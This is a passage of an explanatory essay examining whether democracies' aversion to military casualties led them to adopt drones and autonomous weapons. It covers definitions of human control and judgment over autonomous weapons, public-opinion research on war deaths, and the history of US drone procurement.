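# Casualty aversion and the loss of human control over autonomous weapons

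## What do casualty aversion and human control mean?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had a few for decades, including guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Since the early 2000s they have also bought large numbers of uncrewed systems (vehicles and aircraft with nobody aboard, known as drones when they fly), and software has taken over more and more of their operation. One explanation for this shift is that domestic politics makes democracies reluctant to lose soldiers, so they send machines instead, and the machines then come to act with less and less human supervision.

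Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, made the argument at length. Taken apart, it has four links:

1. Deaths among a country's own troops are politically costly for its leaders.
2. To avoid those deaths, leaders replace soldiers with machines, which people at first operate from a distance.
3. The remotely operated machines gain autonomy, until they can select and attack targets by themselves.
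4. As the machines gain autonomy, human control over the use of force shrinks.

Each link can fail on its own. Voters may accept heavy losses when they believe the country's survival is at stake, as Sauer and Schörnig acknowledge. A government that fears losses can keep its soldiers out of danger without robots, for example by hiring contractors or by bombing while local allies fight on the ground. A government that cares little about losses may still buy drones because they seem cheap.

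Casualty aversion explains the step from remote operation to autonomy least well. A pilot who steers a drone from another continent is already safe, so handing that pilot's decisions to software saves no more lives on the pilot's side. Sauer and Schörnig base their argument on the fear of casualties up to this step, then explain the step itself by speed. They expect automated combat to become so fast that any side that keeps a person in the process will be at a disadvantage. In their words, "Autonomy begets autonomy". An autonomous weapon also need not mean a loss of control, if people limit tightly enough where and when it operates. Evidence for one step in this argument therefore does little to support the next. For example, a poll in which voters recoil from military deaths is no evidence about why an air force bought software that recognises tanks.

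### Whose reluctance?

Casualty aversion is the reluctance of leaders or the public to accept deaths among their own troops. The two groups may respond to different factors.

Public aversion to casualties is an attitude among voters that pollsters can measure, and it varies with the war. Drawing on earlier opinion research, Sauer and Schörnig separate wars of necessity, which a country fights for its survival, from wars of choice, which it fights without such a threat, such as humanitarian interventions. Voters tolerate fewer losses in wars of choice, and further deaths reduce support for a government most when people think the soldiers are dying in vain.

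However, leaders' beliefs about the public are what directly shape policy. A defence minister who expects a backlash will act on that expectation whether or not it is correct. Sauer and Schörnig describe a "casualty trap", in which a government halts an operation to avoid more deaths and so never completes the mission. A government could fall into that trap by misreading its own voters.

Commanders have their own reason to avoid casualties, which does not depend on public opinion. They owe their troops protection, and an army that loses fewer soldiers can fight again the next day. Force protection is the military's term for measures that keep its own personnel from harm, such as armour or a robot that approaches a bomb in place of a person. Outsiders cannot easily tell this duty apart from fear of a political backlash. Koch, in *Of Men and Machines*, recalls that in 2012 the German armed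 forces and defence ministry wanted remotely controlled drones to protect soldiers better on operations. A ministry worried about the next election might want that, but so might officers looking after their own people, so the wish alone does not show that casualty aversion was at work. In the United States the two motives may have merged, since by Sauer and Schörnig's account avoiding military casualties has become a mission goal in itself.

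Risk transfer means moving the danger of war from one's own soldiers to machines, allies, contractors or civilians. The idea comes from the sociologist Martin Shaw, who wrote in 2005 of a Western "risk-transfer war" in which, as Koch summarises it, one rule is to keep Western casualties as low as possible. Force protection overlaps with risk transfer but does not always involve it. Armour plate, for example, protects a soldier without endangering anyone else. But during the air war over the former Yugoslavia, NATO pilots stayed above a minimum height to avoid Serbian anti-aircraft fire, which made their bombing less accurate and shifted risk to people on the ground. A drone appears to offer a better trade-off, because it puts a machine in danger instead of the pilot.

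### One attack, four ways

Suppose an artillery battalion has an armed drone and wants to destroy an enemy howitzer that is shelling it from an orchard fifteen kilometres away.

If the drone is a remotely operated weapon, a person at a distance orders every attack. The operator watches the orchard through the drone's camera, finds the gun, checks that the people next to it are its crew and not fruit pickers, and steers the drone into the gun. If a tractor pulls up in the last seconds, the operator can turn the drone away.

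With terminal guidance, the operator marks the howitzer on a screen and software steers the drone through the last stretch of the flight, even if the radio link drops. A person has still chosen this particular gun, but once the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack when the tractor appears.

With a supervised autonomous weapon, the operator draws a box around the orchard on a map and sets the drone to look for howitzers. When the software matches a shape in the camera image to its model of a howitzer, it begins the attack, while the operator watches and can stop it. If the operator is distracted or hesitates, the attack goes ahead, whereas under remote operation it would not.

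Without a supervisor, the drone is fully autonomous. The operator sets the same box and the same type of target, launches the drone, and does nothing more. The drone may circle for an hour before it strikes, and it may strike something that only resembles a howitzer. The surroundings trigger the weapon, so its user does not know the specific target, or the time or place of the strike. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) identify this as the core problem. The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomy, attacks on specific targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon.

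The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. They classify weapons by who selects the target, not by how sophisticated the machine is. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes supervised weapons, because software still selects the target even though an operator can interrupt. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to more familiar phrases, with a human "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one.

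The boundaries are less clear in practice. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) raises a difficult case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts them one by one, the directive doesn't make clear whether a person has selected those targets.

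The same machine can also operate at different levels of autonomy at different times. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can run a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive explained in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each potential target. Only design choices and operating procedure keep the Altius semi-autonomous. A change of orders can therefore make it autonomous, with little that an outsider could observe.

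### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister assured Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, however, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data. The ministry judged that such an attack could be entirely legal.

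That April, Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law, published *Killer Robots* (2013). The group pointed out that a human will always set some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out almost nothing. It called on the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which it said had three requirements. First, the operator and the planners need information about the target area, the reasons for proposing an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the attack. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. That November, the group took the phrase to diplomats at the United Nations and asked them, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain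 Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), when control ceases to be meaningful.

In a later paper, Article 36 (2016) based the idea on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, with no real awareness of the situation, is not exercising substantive control. The paper also added to the earlier elements of information and accountability. It called for technology that is predictable, reliable and understandable to its users, and for timely human judgment with the possibility of intervening later. Together, these elements mean that someone should know the target and its setting, have time to judge, be able to stop the attack, and bear responsibility for it.

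The words "individual attacks" are important because the laws of war place duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. They must verify that the target is military, weigh the expected harm to civilians, and call the attack off if circumstances change. If a weapon can go from one target to the next without a fresh human decision, "an attack" expands from a strike on one howitzer to a day's fighting across a district, and a single judgment at the outset has to cover all of it. Article 36 adds a rule of thumb that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer time of independent operation make a weapon less predictable and so reduce human control. For example, people have less control over a drone that operates across the whole valley for a day than over the same drone above one orchard for an hour.

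A person can control a weapon in this sense without operating it directly. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of control: limits on the weapon (what it may attack, where and for how long), measures that shape the environment (such as keeping civilians out of the area), and supervision by a person who can intervene. When supervision is limited, a commander can partly compensate by tightening the other two.

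Critics complain that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 replies that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague, and that the word only marks a threshold for governments to define. That is a fair answer, but more than a decade later governments still have not agreed on a legal definition. Many speakers have also shortened the phrase to "meaningful human control", leaving out what is to be controlled. As UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* notes, the shorter phrase might refer to control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack, and a state could satisfy one of these readings while failing another.

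### Control and judgment

The United States refers to human judgment instead of human control. Since 2012 its directive has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the 2023 revision kept this wording. American diplomats have maintained the distinction in UN talks, and in March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" outright, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

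The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible term, since the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. It also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgment, by only approving the computer's recommendations by reflex. Automation might also relieve the operator of basic tasks and leave more time to understand the situation.

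In a separate paper, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that in practice the requirement means a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, without a human in the loop.

Both sides regard it as a failure when an operator presses the button by reflex. They disagree about when the judgment must happen and how much it can cover. Suppose the battalion commander studies the orchard, knows how often the recognition software goes wrong, confines the drone to the box for one hour, and launches it. That may well be enough under the American wording. Under Article 36's tests, it depends on whether the commander has really judged this gun, in this place, at this time. The same decision could not also cover an attack on a second gun.

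### Two ways to lose control

People usually picture the fourth link of the argument as the removal of the person. An operator in the loop becomes a supervisor on the loop, and then the supervisor is removed too. This kind of loss of control is comparatively easy to recognise, because eventually nobody has the job of choosing or stopping the attack.

Human control can also weaken while a person still supervises the weapon or approves its targets. Supervisors may have to divide their attention among several drones, as Sauer and Schörnig observed of drone operators in 2012. Decision-support systems, software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve, can weaken control before anyone launches a weapon. The Lieber Institute recounts reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about twenty seconds on each target proposed by such a system before authorising a strike. It is hard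 to see how anyone could weigh the setting, the grounds for suspicion and the likely harm to bystanders in that time, even with all the information on the screen.

The definitions in the US directive do not capture this second kind of loss. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person selects each target, even if the choice is rushed. A ship's anti-missile gun counts as autonomous, although its crew may understand well what it will fire at and can switch it on only when missiles are likely. The level of autonomy is therefore separate from the amount of human control, and a military could have a person select every target and still lose much of the control that person was meant to provide.

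## Are democracies really unwilling to lose soldiers?

The idea that popular government makes a country wary of losses is older than most democracies. Kant argued in his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace* that a people who must consent to a war will hesitate to start one, because they will have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and live with the debt. A ruler who owns the state, he wrote, gives up nothing, not even hunting or banquets, and can go to war as if to "a pleasure party". Kant was writing about republics, by which he meant representative governments that separate the executive from the legislature, and he thought direct democracy was a kind of despotism.

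Kant wrote only that such citizens "would be very cautious". As Sauer and Schörnig point out, that leaves room for a war whose burdens look acceptable, so anything that lightens the burden on citizens may also make them less cautious. The burden is already lighter where professional soldiers have replaced conscripts, because most voters there can approve a war without expecting to fight in it.

Sauer and Schörnig give two modern reasons why democracies might still be averse to losses. The first is that deaths reduce support for a war, which leaders who need votes fear more than dictators do. The second is that liberal societies believe every individual has rights, including a right to life. Respect for individual life should protect an Afghan villager as much as an American pilot, but fear of losing an election leads governments to protect the pilot first.

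### How deaths affect support for a war

Most research on the electoral reason starts from polls taken during the Korean and Vietnam wars. *Trends in Popular Support for the Wars in Korea and Vietnam* (Mueller, 1971) found that support for both wars began high and fell with the logarithm of American casualties. In a 1973 book, quoted in Miller (2007), Mueller wrote that support dropped by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold.

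For the Korean polls that most closely match the Vietnam ones, Mueller's figures give this equation:

support (%) ≈ 117.4 − 15.5 × log₁₀(casualties)

That puts support at about 71 percent after 1,000 casualties, 55 percent after 10,000 and 40 percent after 100,000. The first drop of about 15 points takes 9,000 more casualties, and the second takes 90,000. A government therefore loses the most support per casualty at the start of a war, which gives it a reason to avoid even a small number of deaths then.

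However, Mueller measured whether people thought the war was a mistake, and someone who thought so could still want to escalate it rather than leave. The wording of the question also affected the answers, and support for the Korean War rose strikingly when pollsters added that the aim was "to stop the Communist invasion".

The equation also has a statistical weakness. A running total of casualties can only go up, so anything else that wears down support over time, such as boredom or rising taxes, would produce a similar curve. Gartner and Segura reanalyzed Mueller's data in *War, casualties, and public opinion* and argued that recent losses matter as well as the total. They found that recent losses helped explain opinion when the casualty rate was rising.

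Scott Gartner, Gary Segura and Michael Wilkening then compared support for the Vietnam War with where the dead came from. According to UC Davis' *Local casualties key to opinion of war, study finds*, they used nine wartime polls of about 6,500 Californians. People were less likely to support the war if their county had recently lost many soldiers. This was true until the Tet Offensive of 1968, while losses were mounting. Shortly afterwards, as deaths slowed, casualties stopped predicting individual opinion, and characteristics such as race and income predicted it better. Comparing counties deals with part of the problem in Mueller's equation, because general weariness with the war would not be concentrated in counties with heavy recent losses.

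Losses may also affect votes. *Battlefield Casualties and Ballot Box Defeat* (2020) reports that American states and counties with higher casualty rates in the wars after 2001 gave more support to Donald Trump, who had campaigned against "stupid wars". This is weaker evidence than the Californian polls, because communities that send many recruits to the army differ from others in ways that also affect how they vote. But even without proof of causation, such results could make politicians worry about the next election.

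### What voters want in return

Casualties alone do not determine public support for a war. Americans turned against the Vietnam War but not the Second World War, even though far more American service members died in the Second World War, about 400,000 in all. In early 1944, only 20 percent of Americans favoured a peace that would have let Hitler keep the territory he then held, including France (Mueller 2000).

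In RAND's *Casualties and Consensus* (1996), Eric Larson compared World War II with seven later American operations, from Korea to Somalia. He concluded that people weigh an operation's likely benefits against its losses, and that their judgment depends heavily on whether political leaders agree. Deaths did not immediately lead the public to demand withdrawal. In both Vietnam and Somalia, the public supported staying until the fate of American prisoners or hostages was settled.

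People's willingness to accept casualties depends on the stakes they perceive, which can change suddenly. In mid-September 2001, 77 percent of Americans favoured military action against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, even if thousands of American troops might become casualties, as Mueller notes in a 2024 paper for the Cato Institute. Larson later reviewed about 100 surveys for RAND's *Americans Will Back Military Action Overseas If They Believe the United States* (2005). He found that the perceived importance of the stakes was the key predictor of support, and that Americans accepted casualties far more readily in the "war on terror" than in any operation of the 1990s.

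This makes the distinction between wars of choice and wars of necessity less clear. Invading Iraq in 2003 was a choice, but most Americans believed that Saddam Hussein was directly connected to the September 11 attacks, so to them it may have felt like self-defence. Leaders who can persuade voters that a war is necessary can also raise the number of deaths those voters will accept, at least until the case for the war is discredited.

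Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler put more weight on whether people expect to win. They followed President George W. Bush's approval ratings from March 2003 to October 2004, controlling for factors such as the economy. Approval rose during the invasion of Iraq despite American deaths, and fell as deaths mounted during the occupation. After the United States handed sovereignty back to an Iraqi government, soldiers kept dying at the same rate, but approval hovered around 50 percent. They inferred that people tolerate deaths as long as they expect success.

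Louis Klarevas debated this reading with Gelpi and Reifler in *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War* (2006). Klarevas objected that by June 2006 about 55 percent of Americans still expected the United States to succeed in Iraq, yet about 60 percent disapproved of Bush's handling of the war. He thought Americans still believed they could win but no longer believed victory was worth more than 2,500 American lives. Gelpi and Reifler replied that the important evidence was how the two measures changed together, and that since October 2004 optimism had fallen by ten points while disapproval had risen by ten. They also noted that 50 percent wanted the troops to stay until Iraq was stable, while only 47 percent wanted them home as soon as possible.

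That reply doesn't settle the matter, because deaths had risen two and a half times over the same period. Deaths and pessimism are also hard to separate, since people judge how a war is going partly by how many soldiers die in it. Sidman and Norpoth (2012) tried to separate them for Korea and Vietnam, using rare polls that asked about the chances of victory, and found that the prospect of victory did affect wartime opinion. Either way, a leader has most to fear from deaths in a war that is going badly and is being fought for reasons voters consider unimportant.

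### Are leaders more averse than voters?

Between September 1998 and June 1999, Feaver and Gelpi asked three groups of Americans for the highest number of American military deaths they would accept in each of three imaginary missions. The groups were 623 military officers, 683 civilian leaders who had never served, and 1,001 members of the general public. The question listed American deaths in earlier wars, from 43 in Somalia to about 400,000 in the Second World War. Lacquement (2004), in *The Casualty-Aversion Myth*, gives the average answers:

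| Mission | Officers | Civilian leaders | Public |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stabilise a democratic government in Congo | 284 | 484 | 6,861 |
| Keep Iraq from obtaining weapons of mass destruction | 6,016 | 19,045 | 29,853 |
| Defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion | 17,425 | 17,554 | 20,172 |

The public's average was the highest for every mission. The gap between the public and the officers was widest for Congo, where the public's average was 24 times the officers', and narrowest for Taiwan, the mission closest to a conventional war.

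Averages are a poor guide here, though, because a few very large answers can raise them sharply. Klarevas showed that half the public would accept no more than 500 deaths in the Iraq mission, and that the most common answer was 100. Only a quarter would accept more than 5,000. Comparing averages therefore cannot show that a typical voter would accept more deaths than a typical officer. Deaths in an imaginary war are also easier to accept, and the list of past losses may have led people to name larger numbers. By the summer of 2006, the real war in Iraq had killed five times as many Americans as the median respondent had said they would accept.

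Still, leaders do seem to have exaggerated the public's aversion to casualties. Steven Kull and I. M. Destler recorded many interviews in which members of Congress, government officials and journalists said the public would not accept casualties. Richard Lacquement, who cites these interviews and was then an army officer teaching at the Naval War College, called this belief a myth. The evidence from California and Iraq shows that voters do care about deaths, so "myth" goes too far if it means they hardly care. There is better support for Lacquement's narrower claim that voters will accept deaths for some purposes and that politicians have considerable room to lead them.

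A mistaken belief of this kind can still affect policy. On the first night of NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, President Bill Clinton said he did not intend to use ground troops. Serbian forces no longer had to prepare for an invasion, so they could disperse and hide their weapons, making them harder to hit from the air. The US Army sent Apache attack helicopters to the region but never got permission to use them inside Kosovo, partly because commanders thought the risk to the crews outweighed what the helicopters could achieve against scattered targets.

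In Afghanistan two years later, leaders were cautious even though they had the public's backing. An adviser to senior Pentagon officials told reporters that worry about casualties had led the Bush administration to rely on air power and small numbers of commandos. At Tora Bora that December, many al-Qaeda fighters, possibly including Osama bin Laden, escaped while Afghan allies did most of the ground fighting. An Afghan commander said he had pleaded with American special forces to block the trails into Pakistan. Lacquement does not claim that fear of casualties was the only reason the Americans didn't block them.

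Such beliefs are hard to correct because a president who avoids losses never finds out whether voters would have accepted them, and the lack of a backlash seems to prove that the caution was wise. Blaming the public can also be convenient. An American admiral who had commanded the NATO force in Bosnia explained his reluctance to hunt war criminals by imagining having to tell a mother in Kansas that her son had died trying to arrest one. Lacquement reads this as the admiral's own opinion about what was worth dying for, presented as the public's. *Casualty Aversion*, a paper from the Naval War College, likewise argues that American leaders attribute to the public an aversion that is partly their own.

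The belief that democracies are unwilling to lose soldiers has also come up in debates about equipment. When the Pentagon considered cancelling the Crusader, a large artillery gun, army officials told members of Congress that cancellation would put soldiers' lives at risk. The Pentagon cancelled it anyway, and the person who drafted the argument lost their job. Opponents of Streetfighter, a plan for many small warships that could fight close to shore, similarly objected that losing even one small crew would be politically intolerable. Removing the crew would answer that objection, whether or not voters would have turned against the navy.

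In a 2024 paper, Mueller interprets the same history differently. He considers American casualty aversion real and the wars after September 11 an exception. The United States left Lebanon after a bomb killed 241 of its troops in 1983, and left Somalia after 18 soldiers died in a firefight ten years later. From 1980 to the end of the century, it lost an average of about 11 service members a year in combat. This is good evidence of how governments behave, but it does not show that voters forced them to act this way. Larson's finding that the public favoured an orderly exit from Somalia suggests that leaders had more freedom than they used.

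### Do autocrats care less?

Kant's contrast between citizens and monarchs implies that autocrats should mind losing soldiers less than democracies do, and Sauer and Schörnig assume this without testing it. Some autocrats have counted on this difference. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein apparently planned to wait out the air campaign and then kill so many soldiers in ground combat that the United States would give up. Bin Laden, who ran a terrorist group and not a state, cited Somalia in his 1996 declaration of war as proof that Americans would leave once enough of them had died. These examples show what both men believed about American voters, but they are little evidence of how many soldiers an autocrat can lose before he faces trouble at home.

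Autocrats may not be able to ignore losses either. A ruler who need not fear voters may still fear his own troops. Saddam worried that his army would overthrow him, so he was wary of issuing it ammunition and kept its heavy equipment out of Baghdad. Russia's record is mixed. In 2015 Vladimir Putin made military deaths in peacetime operations a state secret, which suggests that his government cared how the public would react. In 2022 the mercenary company Wagner recruited thousands of men from Russian prisons and used them in Ukraine with little regard for how many died. One interpretation is that the Russian government worries more about whose families notice the deaths than about how many soldiers die.

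A fair test would compare wars with similar stakes. A democracy on a humanitarian mission may look timid compared with a dictatorship fighting over its own border, but much of the difference could come from the stakes. Iraq shows how far stakes can change behaviour within one country. In 2014 the army that the United States had spent $20 billion building collapsed before the fighters of Islamic State, even where it greatly outnumbered them. Within a few years, Iraqi soldiers and militias were taking heavy losses against the same enemy, after its massacres convinced them that they had to win or die.

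### Who bears the risk instead?

A government that wants to fight but fears losing soldiers can put other people in danger instead. In Martin Shaw's theory of risk-transfer war, Western governments manage war as a set of political risks because voters and the media are watching. According to E-International Relations' *The Remote Warfare Paradox*, Shaw used this to explain why these governments strongly prefer air strikes from a distance to ground troops. The danger then falls on enemy fighters, local allies and the civilians who live among them.

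The campaign against Islamic State between 2014 and 2019 fits the theory closely. The United States supplied advice, intelligence and air strikes, and local forces did most of the fighting. Mueller counts 20 American service members among the tens of thousands killed.

Many civilians also died. Over four months in 2017, American, British and French forces carried out more than 40,000 air and artillery strikes on the Syrian city of Raqqa. The coalition at first acknowledged 23 civilian deaths. Amnesty International and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, later compiled reports of more than 1,600, and identified 641 of the dead by name. The coalition accepted 159 of these cases.

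The numbers from Raqqa do not prove that Western governments moved the risk onto its residents, because ground assaults on cities also kill civilians and nobody knows how many would have died if American infantry had led this one. The trade-off is easier to see in Kosovo, where NATO's pilots had to fly at 15,000 feet or higher. Lacquement considers it plausible but not proven that tactics riskier for NATO would have ended that war sooner, with fewer deaths overall.

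Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in the Kosovo war, wrote that future enemies would exploit Western reluctance by forcing the same choice between accidentally harming civilians and risking one's own people on the ground. Kosovo and Raqqa suggest that democracies faced with that choice tend to protect their own soldiers first. This fits the electoral reason for casualty aversion much better than the moral one.

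It is less clear that voters want this. Johns and Davies asked whether the public shared journalists' and scholars' long-standing focus on military deaths, or whether support for wars would fall if foreign civilian deaths received more attention. Walsh and Schulzke (2018) report in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that some scholars conclude foreign civilians barely figure in people's judgments, while more recent work suggests that many people care a good deal about sparing them. Governments may again be assuming that the public is harsher than it is.

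Transferring risk can also weaken the check that Kant relied on, which was that citizens would restrain their governments because they would bear the costs of war. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the American president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. When the bombing of Libya approached that limit in 2011, Barack Obama's lawyers argued that it could continue without a vote in Congress because it did not count as hostilities. They based this partly on the absence of American ground troops and of any serious threat of American casualties.

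## Did casualty aversion build the drone fleets?

The second link in the argument is that fear of losses led governments to buy machines. If it did, the officials responsible should have talked about casualties at the time, and they should have bought machines first for the jobs most likely to get someone killed. Governments that answer to voters should also own more drones than governments that don't. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which bought early and debated its purchases in public.

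### From Mogadishu to Section 220

After 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States spent the rest of the decade protecting its people mostly with weapons it already had, rather than turning straight to robots. When al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in August 1998, Clinton responded with cruise missile strikes on targets in Sudan and Afghanistan, which put no pilot or soldier at risk. Chavez and Gannon (2023) begin with those strikes in a study of American military operations from 1989 to 2021. They found that presidents with higher disapproval ratings tended to use higher-technology means of force. This fits the casualty-aversion argument, since an unpopular president has more to fear from losses. But the finding is about how presidents used the arsenal, so it is weaker evidence about why the Pentagon bought it.

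The air war over Kosovo the following year ended without an American combat death because NATO's minimum flying height protected the pilots. This again did not depend on drones, so a government averse to casualties could evidently avoid them while keeping pilots in the cockpit.

In March 2000 John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed ordering the services to buy planes and tanks without crews. In an interview in Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000), he compared the American death tolls from the Second World War to Vietnam with "zero combat deaths in Kosovo". He concluded that the country would never again permit losses on the old scale, so uncrewed vehicles should take over the high-risk missions. He saw the driving force as a culture that lets soldiers go to war only if none of them "get hurt".

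Few people with real influence over the budget stated the second link as plainly as Warner did. But he also wanted to help recruitment. The military was losing skilled technicians to private companies, and he thought advanced equipment would attract young people who wanted to learn a trade on it. Other supporters had different reasons. Paul Hoeper, who was in charge of buying the Army's weapons, wanted to get rid of the tons of armour that protect a vehicle's crew, because a lighter army could reach a distant crisis sooner. Boeing was already developing a combat drone that could bomb anti-aircraft sites so often that a country like Iraq would not have time to repair them, as it could between raids by crewed bombers.

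Congress adopted a version of the plan later that year. Section 220 of *Public Law 106–398*, which contains the defence authorisation for 2001, set the armed forces the goal of making one third of the "operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" uncrewed by 2010 and one third of "operational ground combat vehicles" uncrewed by 2015.

The one-third target applied to narrowly defined fleets, not to all the country's bombers and tanks. The deep-strike fleet meant the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for 2010, plus at least 30 new drones able to get through working air defences. Thirty drones would be a third of a fleet of ninety, so the target concerned dozens of aircraft. Ground vehicles counted only if the Army acquired them through a single new programme, the Future Combat System. Warner had spoken of spending $200 million to $300 million, and Congress reserved $100 million for demonstration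 programmes run with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Section 220 does not mention casualties. Congress wanted vehicles without crews but left open how much the machines would decide. The goals refer to "remotely controlled technology", but the definition of an eligible vehicle covers any "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or remotely controlled system" that can return and go out again.

The armed forces missed both goals. The main candidate for the air goal was Boeing's X-45, which first flew in May 2002. Two months later, Tirpak reported in *Heavyweight Contender* that the Air Force had kept adding missions and range, which had made the planned version a third larger, more complex and more expensive. It also risked competing with the F-35 fighter for money. Boeing's chief executive had warned in 2000 that building such aircraft would be easier than paying for them while also paying for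 new crewed fighters. No drone of this kind had joined the deep-strike fleet by 2010.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he would restructure the Future Combat System, the ground programme to which Congress had tied its goal, and cancel its crewed vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV) Program*. As the 2015 deadline approached, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, admitted that the Army would fall well short of the goal. She called the target "pretty aggressive" and blamed expense and technical difficulty, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. The one American programme that a sponsor had openly justified by the fear of casualties therefore produced very little, at least by its own measure.

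### Why Predator and Reaper succeeded

The drones that the United States did buy in large numbers began with the Predator, an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft made by General Atomics. After the Air Force and the CIA armed it with Hellfire missiles, it attacked targets in Afghanistan, Yemen and Iraq. A larger version, later named the Reaper, first flew in February 2001 and could carry up to eight Hellfires, compared with the Predator's two. By about 2003, Air Force Magazine reported, the Pentagon expected to spend $10 billion on drones over the decade, after spending about $3 billion in the 1990s.

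General John Jumper, then head of the Air Force, was not impressed by the lack of a pilot alone. He had asked a group working on combat drones whether anyone would be considering the aircraft if "it weren't for the novelty of not having a man in it". Nobody answered, and he took that to mean no. General Hal Hornburg, who was in charge of the combat fleet, wanted drones "to do more than just be unmanned".

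The Predator did offer endurance. It could typically stay up for more than 24 hours, while its operators on the ground could work in shifts. Dyke Weatherington, the Pentagon official who coordinated drone planning, made the same point about the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. It carried less and had less power than the U-2, a crewed spy plane with a similar purpose, but it could keep watching for far longer.

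The Pentagon's choice of drones also suggests that endurance mattered more than saving pilots. The Air Force intended the X-45 to attack air defences, which is among the most dangerous jobs a pilot can have. The Predator mostly flew over enemies who had few weapons that could reach it, where a pilot would have been fairly safe too. In 2006 the Pentagon restructured the programme that included the X-45, and at the same time sped up its purchases of Predators and Global Hawks to nearly double the coverage they provided. If its main purpose had been to save pilots, it would probably have favoured the X-45 instead.

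This argument has two limits. First, the alternative to a Predator was not always a piloted aircraft. In Yemen, for instance, it might have been soldiers on the ground, who would have faced far more danger. Second, a pilot shot down there could be taken prisoner, and as Government Executive noted in 2000, a drone denies the enemy the chance to march a captured pilot through jeering crowds. A drone can therefore spare a government a political disaster even where the risk per flight is low.

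The other reason is that drones were only part of the uncrewed arsenal. The Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* reports that ground robots had responded to more than 11,000 incidents involving improvised bombs by October 2006. Bomb disposal is the best evidence for the second link because the robots directly replaced people in mortal danger, although it may reflect commanders' concern for their troops more than politicians' concern for votes. Even here, the link implies little about weapons, since a robot that inspects a roadside bomb does not attack anyone.

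### Were they simply cheaper, or simply possible?

Cost is a harder rival explanation to assess, because people believed drones were cheap before anyone had worked out what they cost. A Predator's airframe and equipment cost about $4.5 million. Weatherington expected further savings from training, since crewed combat aircraft spend about 90 percent of their flying life outside combat. Once commanders trusted the drones, they would not need to fly them every day to keep pilots in practice.

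But the drones crashed often. The Air Force put the Predator's accident rate for 2002 at 32.8 per 100,000 flying hours, and congressional researchers calculated in 2003 that drones had accidents a hundred times as often as crewed aircraft. Weatherington objected that no drone had yet flown 100,000 hours, so the rate was extrapolated from early results. The drones also needed many people to operate them. An Air Force general, quoted in Shephard Media's *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*, called such aircraft unmanned in name only, and Sauer and Schörnig cite a report that a single Predator or Reaper required as many as 170 staff to launch, fly and repair it and to handle the pictures it collected.

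The two motives are hard to separate in practice. Hornburg remembered a time when "Predators crashed and no one really cared". Nobody cared because the aircraft was cheap and because there was nobody in it. As the sensors became more expensive than the aircraft, the Air Force started to care about crashes, and the drones lost some of the expendability that had made them attractive.

Technology better explains when the drone fleets appeared than why they took the form they did. The wish to bomb without risking a crew is much older than the Predator. In a Second World War project called Aphrodite, the American military packed old bombers with explosives and tried to fly them into German targets by radio control. The planes couldn't take off by themselves, so two men had to get each one into the air and then parachute out. Schneider and MacDonald report in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* that Aphrodite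 and its naval counterpart flew 14 missions, hit none of their targets and killed four crew members. Better radios and computers eventually made remotely operated aircraft practical. But they don't explain why the United States bought those aircraft rather than, say, more long-range missiles or better naval mines, which technology also allowed.

### The silver bullet that might come back

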